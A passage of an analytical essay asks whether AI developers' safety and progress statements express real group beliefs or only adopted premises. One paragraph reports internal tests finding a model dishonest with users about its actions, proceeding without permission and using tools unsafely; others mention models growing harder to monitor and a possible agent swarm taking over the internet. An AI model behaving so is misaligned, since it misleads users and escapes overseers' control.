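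This "we believe" expresses a judgment about what developers should do, and only indirectly indicates how hard OpenAI thinks alignment is. The words "new era" link to *An Alien Mind*, an essay that OpenAI's *Safety Systems* page describes as Jakub Pachocki's reflections on the challenge of keeping AI aligned. By citing the essay for a claim in its own name, OpenAI went some way toward adopting the personal view of Pachocki, its chief scientist. It is unclear how much of the essay OpenAI meant to endorse, because the link alone doesn't show that.

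OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and said that they are hard to do as rigorously as in aviation because complexity emerges with each new level of capability. It also expected its guidelines to change as it gained experience. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and not later use of a model inside or outside the company. Most of OpenAI's post is therefore about policy, which is something people accept.

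IT之家, a Chinese technology site, reports in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* that under OpenAI's proposed guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case and any of them could veto the training run. They include the head or a vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. These managers look very much like operative members, and letting each of them block the decision resembles Gilbert's requirement that everyone express readiness.

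Even unanimous approval, however, would not show that the managers believed a model was aligned. The head of safety might doubt its alignment but approve the run because the model cannot reach the internet. The managers would have agreed that the run was safe enough, a judgment in which alignment is only one of several considerations. For de Ridder's purposes, their recorded dissents would be more useful than their signatures, because dissents could show whether a manager distrusted the procedure or just its result. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz suggests also giving vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one level of management. More people would then have to support each decision.

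OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, reported on the same day, is a better test of whether the company responds to evidence. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. In internal tests, the model did worse on alignment than GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had begun to release less than a month earlier. It was not always honest with users about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

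OpenAI had good commercial reasons to release the model anyway, because Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which Mowshowitz thinks gave Anthropic a clear lead. Although those interests hadn't changed, OpenAI changed its plans when the test results changed, as a company would if it believed its own alignment tests.

The rejectionist's best reply relies on Sam Altman's explanation on CNBC that the decision was in the "normal course" of business and that the model would not have been good for users. A carmaker can cancel a car with bad brakes without having any view about how hard brakes are to make. Jain's and Altman's explanations are compatible, since an assistant that misleads its users is both a bad product and a badly aligned one. But they suggest different things about what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved and safety researchers distrusted. If OpenAI set a minimum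 score before it ran the tests, and would have applied it to a very profitable model, then it based the decision on the results and not on the product's prospects.

The decision also gives some indication of how hard OpenAI thinks the problem is. The company hopes to train future models from the same base model, which makes sense only if it thinks further training can correct the faults. OpenAI seems to have treated the failure as a setback in one training run rather than as evidence that its methods had stopped working.

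System cards could supply similar evidence with each new model. Suppose a developer rates the alignment risk from one model "very low" and the risk from its successor, two months later, "low". A company gains nothing obvious by admitting to more risk, so the change would suggest that it was basing its ratings on its results. But readers would still need to know why the rating changed. The new model may have behaved worse in tests, or it may have behaved just as well but been capable of more damage when it misbehaved. The company may also have changed what the ratings mean. Readers would learn much about the difficulty of alignment only if the new model had behaved worse.

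### Later statements from OpenAI

At the end of September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT. His lawyers treated OpenAI's public warnings as admissions, writing in a passage that Mowshowitz reproduces that the defendants "themselves concede" that their service poses an existential risk to humankind. A company in this position can reduce its legal exposure by saying less about danger, even if its evidence about alignment stays the same.

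OpenAI repeated the claim in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18. It wrote that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm" and therefore depended heavily on security measures to restrict what models could do during research. This is modest evidence that OpenAI believes the claim, because the claim is uncomfortable and repeating it had become riskier. It is only modest because the rest of the post describes OpenAI's safeguards at length, and a company that admits a problem and describes its precautions might reassure a judge more than one that denies the problem.

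The sentence is partly a refusal to rely on something, as was OpenAI's earlier caution about alignment by default. But OpenAI also says that alignment is less certain during training than later. This is a claim about the models, and OpenAI's own tests could show it to be wrong. The most useful unpublished evidence would be how confident OpenAI's safety advisers are that a model is aligned at each stage. If they were privately almost certain that their models were aligned, the sentence would express little more than a precaution.

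In an earlier statement on AI policy, from September, OpenAI said that "confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress". If the company follows this rule, outsiders can learn something about its confidence in safety from its pauses. They can learn less from its decisions to continue, because the company could satisfy the rule by being confident in its sandbox (an isolated computing environment) rather than in alignment.

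Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in a post about limits on superintelligence. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on December 1 that they argued even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. They proposed common safety standards to limit how far AI systems may surpass humans. The limits could change as trust in safety and alignment techniques grew and as human abilities developed. In OpenAI's view, society should decide how far superintelligence may go beyond human intelligence.

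In 2023, OpenAI presented alignment as the central technical problem of superintelligence. Altman and Brockman later claimed that solving it might not be enough. The two statements are compatible, because the Superalignment post also called for new institutions of governance, but Altman and Brockman were more pessimistic about what technical work can achieve. Their claim rests partly on OpenAI's finding that models become harder to monitor as they become more capable, which is the right kind of reason for a belief.

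Altman and Brockman also had a practical reason. According to InfoCom, OpenAI said that common standards would let companies keep developing more capable models without putting more careful companies at a disadvantage. A rejectionist could say that OpenAI adopted the gloomier claim because that claim supports rules that would also bind its competitors. Internal drafts might show whether OpenAI's researchers reached the conclusion about control before or after its executives wanted the standards.

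### What people say under their own names

Senior staff often give details that their companies leave out. Anthropic's *Core views* includes no probabilities for its three scenarios, whereas Evan Hubinger's personal estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is above 10 percent. The company's text is consistent with his estimate, but also with an estimate of 1 percent. If Anthropic adopted Hubinger's estimate as its own, many of his colleagues might have to label theirs as personal views.

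In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a signed essay from November 2026, Dario Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because the risks depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do. This is consistent with his having put the chance of a very bad outcome at 25 percent, since a person can estimate how likely people are to make bad choices without thinking that anything compels them to. Hubinger and Amodei could agree completely about how hard alignment is and differ only about how well the industry will behave.

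In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's conclusion that with the right choices "we can make [the risks] very small". If one of those choices is to stop building, this is compatible with the possibility, left open in 2023, that safety is unsolvable. Amodei does mention developers who are willing, or legally required, to hold back a model. If stopping is not one of the choices, his claim rules out the pessimistic scenario, which Anthropic promised to keep in mind until it had sufficient evidence against it.

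Mowshowitz thinks that Amodei "has to take this position" because Anthropic's strategy of leading by example makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risks to an acceptable level. He also complains that Amodei asserts the claim more than he argues for it. The first point is Wray's argument applied to a single executive, and it is weak by itself. The strategy depends on the claim being true whether Amodei adopted the claim for the sake of the strategy or the strategy because of the claim. Amodei says that he reached this view while deciding whether to work in AI at all, and he dates his early work on AI's risks to 2016, long before Anthropic existed. If notes or letters from that time confirm that he already held the view, he cannot have adopted it to justify the company.

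Organizations can make personal opinions easier to recognize. MIRI published a reply to OpenAI's 2025 document in a series with a notice at the top. According to the notice, the pieces express the opinions of their named authors and do not claim to speak for all of MIRI. This serves the same purpose as Gilbert's preamble, but for a whole series. The status of OpenAI's alignment research blog is less clear. OpenAI describes its posts as "written by researchers, for researchers", which suggests that they do not speak for the company, but they appear on its website under its name.

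### The readings side by side

The last column of the table gives the more plausible interpretation on the public evidence, assuming that groups can have beliefs.

| Claim or decision | Best joint-commitment reading | Best rejectionist reading | Unpublished fact that would help | More plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three scenarios, March 2023 | Leaders with different odds all stood behind "plausible" | Only an open question justified the company's strategy | Whether leaders decided in advance what would count as sufficient evidence | Belief about the uncertainty, acceptance of the cautious premise |
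| OpenAI's Superalignment post, July 2023 | The company stood behind an argument and let outsiders judge success | Optimism helped to recruit researchers | How much computing power the team received | Belief that existing techniques would fail; the optimism is undecided |
| OpenAI's view of deployment, 2025 | Leaders revised a shared view as AI improved gradually | The new view justified selling the models | What leaders thought before ChatGPT's release | Undecided |
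| OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, September 2026 | Managers with vetoes stand behind each case | The guidelines are a policy for continuing to train | What dissenting managers wrote | Acceptance |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The company trusted its alignment tests at some cost | It withdrew a bad product | Whether it set the passing score beforehand | Belief, but about one model |
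| OpenAI's statement that it cannot fully rely on alignment, November 2026 | The company repeated a costly claim | Admitting the problem made its safeguards look better | How confident its safety advisers were | Both a belief and a precaution |
| Altman and Brockman on the limits of alignment, reported December 2026 | Findings about monitoring led the company to a gloomier view | The claim supports rules that would bind rivals | Whether the conclusion came before the proposal | Undecided |

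## Official claims about AI progress

Claims about the pace of AI progress are easier to check than claims about alignment because many include a date or a number. Developers make them in at least four ways. They state the assumptions behind a safety plan, classify a model as dangerous before they are sure it is, forecast when more powerful systems will arrive, and report measurements of their own progress along with future targets. The five tests give varied results for these claims, whereas a rejectionist would say that a company only ever accepts them.

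### Google DeepMind's five assumptions

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing AI from seriously harming humanity. Its thirty authors, who include the company's co-founder Shane Legg, present the plan as the company's own. The plan rests on five assumptions about AI progress.

| Assumption | Main argument that it is true | What follows for the plan |
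|---|---|---|
| Current methods will continue to dominate | More computing power, more data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, and all three can plausibly keep growing until 2030 | Choose safety measures that work with today's training methods |
| AI will not stop at the human level | Programs already far outplay the best people at chess and Go, and the authors found no principled reason why progress should stop there | Use AI to help supervise AI |
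| Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive | Forecasts vary widely, and forecasts about technology often fail | Have measures ready to use at any time |
| Progress may accelerate | Some economic models and studies of software research allow for runaway growth | Use AI to speed up safety research too |
| Progress is roughly continuous | Large jumps are rare in technologies that many people are working to improve | Test the plan step by step, and leave the risks of far more capable systems for later |

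Shah and colleagues argue at length that their assumptions are true, whereas Bratman's planner needed only a prudent figure and never argued that her building would cost $180,000. Shah and colleagues also explain how the first assumption could turn out false. If current methods stopped producing progress, much of their research would lose its purpose, but AI would also stop becoming more dangerous. If researchers abandoned those methods for better ones, Google DeepMind would have to rethink its whole approach.

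They also have a practical reason for the first assumption. They focus on current methods partly because they think these are the most likely route to very capable AI, and partly "as a matter of pragmatism", since nobody can plan without some basic picture of how AI will develop. They call the full set "background assumptions and beliefs", which suits this mixture of belief and practical acceptance. Someone who doubted that current methods would last could still accept the first assumption for the practical reason.

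The assumption about acceleration combines belief and acceptance in one sentence. Shah and colleagues define it as the claim that AI could plausibly set off accelerating growth, "such that we should consider this a serious factor in our planning". Part of their evidence is a model of research that Erdil and colleagues fitted to data. If AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed stock of chips, better software has the same effect as a larger research staff. It leads to further improvements, but each one makes the next harder to find. The growth rate of software efficiency, A, is then proportional to A^(λ − β), where λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress and β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

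Each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the one before if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. With β set to 1, for example, an r of 1.2 makes each doubling about an eighth shorter than the last, and an r of 0.83 makes it about an eighth longer.

The estimate of 0.83 is for computer chess, where the data are best. Its standard error is 0.15, so a true value above 1 is less likely but still quite possible. The median estimate across four other fields was above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. The model also leaves out the experiments that research requires, which makes it too optimistic about growth. It leaves out any increase in the number of chips too, which makes it too pessimistic.

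Shah and colleagues conclude that runaway progress might happen and that "we should be prepared for this eventuality". So they believe that acceleration is possible and accept it as a premise for planning. These numbers don't justify concluding that runaway progress will happen.

If progress never accelerates, the company will have prepared for something that didn't happen. But a mistake about continuity could be disastrous, because the company relies on that assumption to justify setting aside the risks of much more capable systems. Shah and colleagues grant that if AI jumped in one step from chatbots to a system that made all human work obsolete, they would very likely have missed some major problem. They add, "Luckily, AI progress does not appear to be this discontinuous." A rejectionist will point out that this conclusion is convenient for a company that builds AI one step at a time.

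The authors do, however, cite a study in which people could predict scores on broad tests of ability to within 20 percentage points when computing power grew tenfold. That margin is wide, since a model expected to score 60 percent might score 40 or 80, but the study bears on whether the assumption is true. The authors also say that surprises would be tolerable if they were not too large, too frequent or too general. Belief is the better reading here, because the plan depends on the assumption being true and the authors treat it as something that evidence could overturn.

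One of their smaller claims can be used to test how they respond to new evidence. They set aside "goal drift", in which a system's goals change as it learns during use, partly because AI was poor at picking up new skills on the spot. They cited ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. In July 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5 percent on the original version. The foundation has since made harder versions, so this score doesn't prove that AI is now good at picking up new skills. But if the researchers believed the reason they gave, they should now reconsider goal drift. If they leave it aside without comment, they may have put it off mainly because they had enough other work to do.

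### From "treating as High" to "we now believe"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and requires stronger safeguards at each. These levels include High and, above it, Critical. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse websites and carry out tasks for its users. OpenAI wrote, "We have decided to treat this launch as High capability" in biology and chemistry. The threshold for High was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this.

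People decide how to treat a model, but they don't normally decide what to believe about it. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) was careful about this difference and stated a belief about the precaution. He could not say for sure that the model had the dangerous ability, but he said, "I believe it would have been deeply irresponsible to release this model" without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI used almost the same wording when it classified GPT-5.

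By the five tests, OpenAI's classification is acceptance, and OpenAI said so openly. Its reason was the harm a mistake could do, and it claimed no particular degree of confidence. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interpreted the classification correctly when it wrote in *Risky Business* that OpenAI believes there is a risk that the model could help novices. If OpenAI had thought there was no such risk, it would have had no reason to be cautious.

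In OpenAI's cybersecurity classifications, acceptance first differed from belief and then matched it again. In November 2025, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model, did not reach High, but it expected later models to do so "in the near future". In a post on cyber resilience, OpenAI said that it was "planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach 'High'". Although it had prepared for the possibility that the next programming model, GPT-5.2-Codex, would reach High, OpenAI concluded in its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* that this model also fell short.

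OpenAI could no longer say this about its next model. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, treated the model as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI again lacked definitive evidence, but chose the classification because "we cannot rule out the possibility" that the model was capable enough. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was less careful, posting that it was the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity". Fortune (2026) explained the classification in terms of what OpenAI believes about the model's abilities.

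Altman may have meant "hits" as shorthand for the classification. But he used no preamble, and on Gilbert's account his colleagues had the standing to object that they had agreed on a weaker claim. The reporter made the same mistake as the journalist in the precaution example. Seven months later OpenAI still described GPT-5.3-Codex as the first model it had "treated as" High, so it apparently never adopted Altman's stronger claim.

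GPT-6 Astra is the clearest case of a change from one attitude to the other. On August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. A model is at this level if it can either find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had come to its conclusion the night before, based on a few days of tests. It tightened its security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements.

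None of this required OpenAI to believe that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By August 18, OpenAI had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* of "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On September 1, it wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026), "We now believe Astra meets the Critical cybersecurity capability threshold".

OpenAI had been gathering evidence in the meantime. Astra had scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the material in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of the protections of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened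 operating system. If OpenAI had needed only a premise for its security measures, it already had one on August 7. It had reason to discount a perfect score and build a harder test only if it wanted to know whether the premise was true.

As OpenAI became surer that Astra was dangerous, it relaxed some of its restrictions because it thought its safeguards had improved. On August 28 it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra, and on September 1 it said it would soon release the model, with limits on the most advanced cyber abilities. If the classification were just another name for the policy, the restrictions should have tightened as OpenAI's confidence grew. It seems more accurate to say that OpenAI came to believe something stronger than the premise it had been acting on than that its acceptance turned into belief.

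A skeptic could still object that the published examples cover only one browser and one operating system, hardly "many" critical systems, so the designation may still be partly precautionary. The skeptic could add that calling a product dangerously capable also advertises it as very capable. But the designation had drawbacks too. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards could interrupt customers' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

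In the same post, OpenAI also said it believed that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. This belief was much more convenient than the first. OpenAI may sincerely hold both, but only the first would have been easy to leave out. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to trick it into forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Whether that is good enough depends on OpenAI's other safeguards and on how much risk it is willing to run.

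### Dates for powerful AI

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House recommendations for a national AI plan. It said it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on their own for days or weeks. It cited an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, when it gave the date. This resembles Gilbert's case of a leader who settles the group's view, except that Anthropic repeated the view in its own name.

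The view also set Amodei apart from many others in the field. "I am indeed one of the most bullish about AI capabilities improving very fast," he says in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). He explains that he wanted to speak more forcefully as AI systems became more powerful, which is the right kind of reason. But Anthropic's annualized revenue also grew, from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to nearly $4.5 billion in July. The evidence for fast progress and the rewards for predicting it increased together, as they did with OpenAI's view of deployment.

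Anthropic's forecast has partly come true. A model that finds unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turns them into a working attack is doing the work of highly trained specialists. But skill at hacking falls far short of mastery of most fields, and by the fall of 2026 nobody had shown that any system met the whole description. Even if the forecast had come true in full, that would not prove that Anthropic had believed it, just as a final cost of exactly $180,000 would not prove that the planner had expected to pay that much for the building.

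If the date passes without such systems, Anthropic's response will be better evidence. The company might push the date back and explain which part of its reasoning failed. If it instead keeps the date and quietly lowers the standard for "powerful AI", that would suggest the claim had served some other purpose.

In June 2026, Anthropic published a more cautious forecast in *When AI builds itself*. It said that if the existing trend held, AI systems could do tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. Someone can believe a conditional forecast without believing that the event will happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an Anthropic researcher thinks the trend has a 50 percent chance of holding. She gives such systems a 90 percent chance of existing in 2027 if it holds and a 10 percent chance if it doesn't. Her overall credence is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 50 percent, so she is confident of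 the conditional but has no settled belief about whether such systems will exist in 2027.

A slowdown in 2027 would not show that Anthropic had been wrong, because this forecast only covers what happens if the trend continues. The careful wording may reflect real uncertainty, but Anthropic also had a legal reason to be careful, because on June 1 it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement for a public share offering. The March 2025 forecast is therefore more revealing, though less careful, because the company that made it can be embarrassed if it proves wrong.

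Amodei himself has continued to make bolder forecasts. In September 2026 he warned, in Boston 25 News' paraphrase, that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That period runs from March to September 2027, but he would not be proved wrong if no swarm appeared by then, because he was describing what AI could be capable of.

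### A goal met and a goal set

In a September 2026 post on research acceleration, OpenAI reported that, by its own measurements, it had achieved its goal of an automated "research intern". By this it meant a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work. It also set itself the goal of an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

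OpenAI's claim that it has its intern is either true or false, and the company supported it with measurements, so it looks like a belief. But OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and judged whether it had been met. The physicists at CDF worried about adjusting their selection rules after seeing which collisions would pass, and a company could adjust the meaning of "intern" in the same way. This concern would be smaller if OpenAI fixed its definition before it ran the measurements. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, which might not meet a strict definition of an intern who can work for days.

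The target for 2028, like the four-year goal for Superalignment, is neither a belief nor an acceptance, but readers can infer something about both from it. A company that sincerely aims at a date presumably doesn't think that meeting it is impossible, though it may think failure is more likely than success. It also has to plan as if it might succeed, for example by reserving chips for the work.

This makes it easy for a reader to mistake a target for a forecast. Suppose OpenAI thinks it has a 30 percent chance of building an automated researcher by March 2028. It can honestly announce that target, but an investor who takes it as a prediction will be far too confident. Outsiders could check OpenAI's beliefs only if it published a probability with the target.

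### Two accounts of the pace at Anthropic

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei described AI progress as "drastically faster". The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released the same month, reported no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that the company could attribute to AI. Someone who read only the essay would probably form a very different impression from someone who read only the card.

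The statements do not contradict each other. Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure of ability and now gain 24. The company has also bought more chips and hired more researchers, and would now gain 16 points a year without help from its own models. Progress is 2.4 times as fast as before, which the company could reasonably call drastic. But AI has multiplied the pace by only 24/16, or 1.5, so the company cannot say that AI has doubled it.

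If AI doubled the pace for only two months, the doubling was not sustained. The two statements may also have different subjects, because Amodei was writing about the industry and the system card is about Anthropic's own research.

He came closer to a conflict when he wrote in the essay that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, "is starting to happen across the industry". But self-improvement can start long before it doubles the pace of research. In the example, AI accounts for a third of the yearly gain, and a chief executive could fairly say that self-improvement has begun.

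On Gilbert's account, the finding in the card is Anthropic's view, whereas "drastically faster" in the essay is Amodei's own unless the company has authorized him to speak for it in his essays. A summativist would want to ask the researchers what they believe, since they might agree with both statements or find one misleading.

The card is the better evidence of a belief, mainly because it addresses a precise question, and new measurements could change the answer. The finding's modest tone alone is not a reason to trust it, because Anthropic also had something to gain from finding that AI had not yet doubled the pace. Developers normally have to adopt stricter safeguards once they report that a model has crossed one of their own danger thresholds.

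### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its now-public share prospectus on October 26, 2026, and amended it on November 2, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. The people behind such a document are easier to identify than those behind an unsigned post, because U.S. law requires the chief executive and a majority of the directors to sign a registration statement. They can be liable if it misleads investors.

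Anthropic returned to the question of pace in an amended version, where it said it might soon reach its own threshold of "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress", according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which cites a TechCrunch report. Anthropic had not found that any current model exceeded the threshold, and it was still evaluating the data. This fits both the system card and the essay, since AI may not yet have sharply accelerated Anthropic's research but may soon do so.

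Anthropic also admitted that it had not always recognized a significant acceleration immediately and might miss one in the future. This makes the system card's report that the company found no sustained doubling weaker evidence that there was none. It also complicates Schwengerer's claim that groups can easily find out what they believe, because the directors may know exactly what they have agreed to say about the pace of research and still be wrong about the pace.

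In its S-1 filing, Anthropic warns investors that self-improving AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". CBS News adds that systems could pass their flaws on to later models in ways that are hard to detect or repair. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies self-improvement as the core of the company's business plan and says that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve it.

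CBS News puts Anthropic's expected value at more than $1 trillion, which makes sense only if its future models are far more useful than its present ones. This gives Anthropic a motive to say that progress is fast. Wray's argument that groups adopt views as means to their goals would apply to almost everything the company tells investors about progress.

A developer's motive for claiming progress is weaker evidence of insincerity than it seems, because a claim can be both useful and believed. An oil company that has struck oil will gladly tell its shareholders, and its geologists will believe it too. The benefit explains why the company announced the find, but to learn why the geologists concluded there was oil, one would have to look at the drilling results.

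Anthropic's financial commitments are more informative than its statements. National Law Review puts its contractual obligations at $895.4 billion. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Anthropic must pay for $111 billion of computing from Google, $110 billion from Amazon and $31 billion from Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". A company that had adopted its optimism only for the prospectus would be unlikely to commit so much. For a functionalist, these contracts are good evidence that Anthropic believes demand for its models will keep growing.

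A rejectionist can reply that a company's spending shows only which premise it is planning on. As with precautions, a large enough payoff could justify enormous spending on a future the company considers unlikely.

We could learn more from a case in which Anthropic's evidence conflicted with its interests. Suppose that, after the company has sold its shares, it finds that AI is speeding up research less than before, while it still has hundreds of billions of dollars of computing to pay for. If it publishes the lower figure as promptly as it would have published a higher one, it believes what it says about progress. If it stops reporting the measure, it more likely had only accepted a premise that was good for business.
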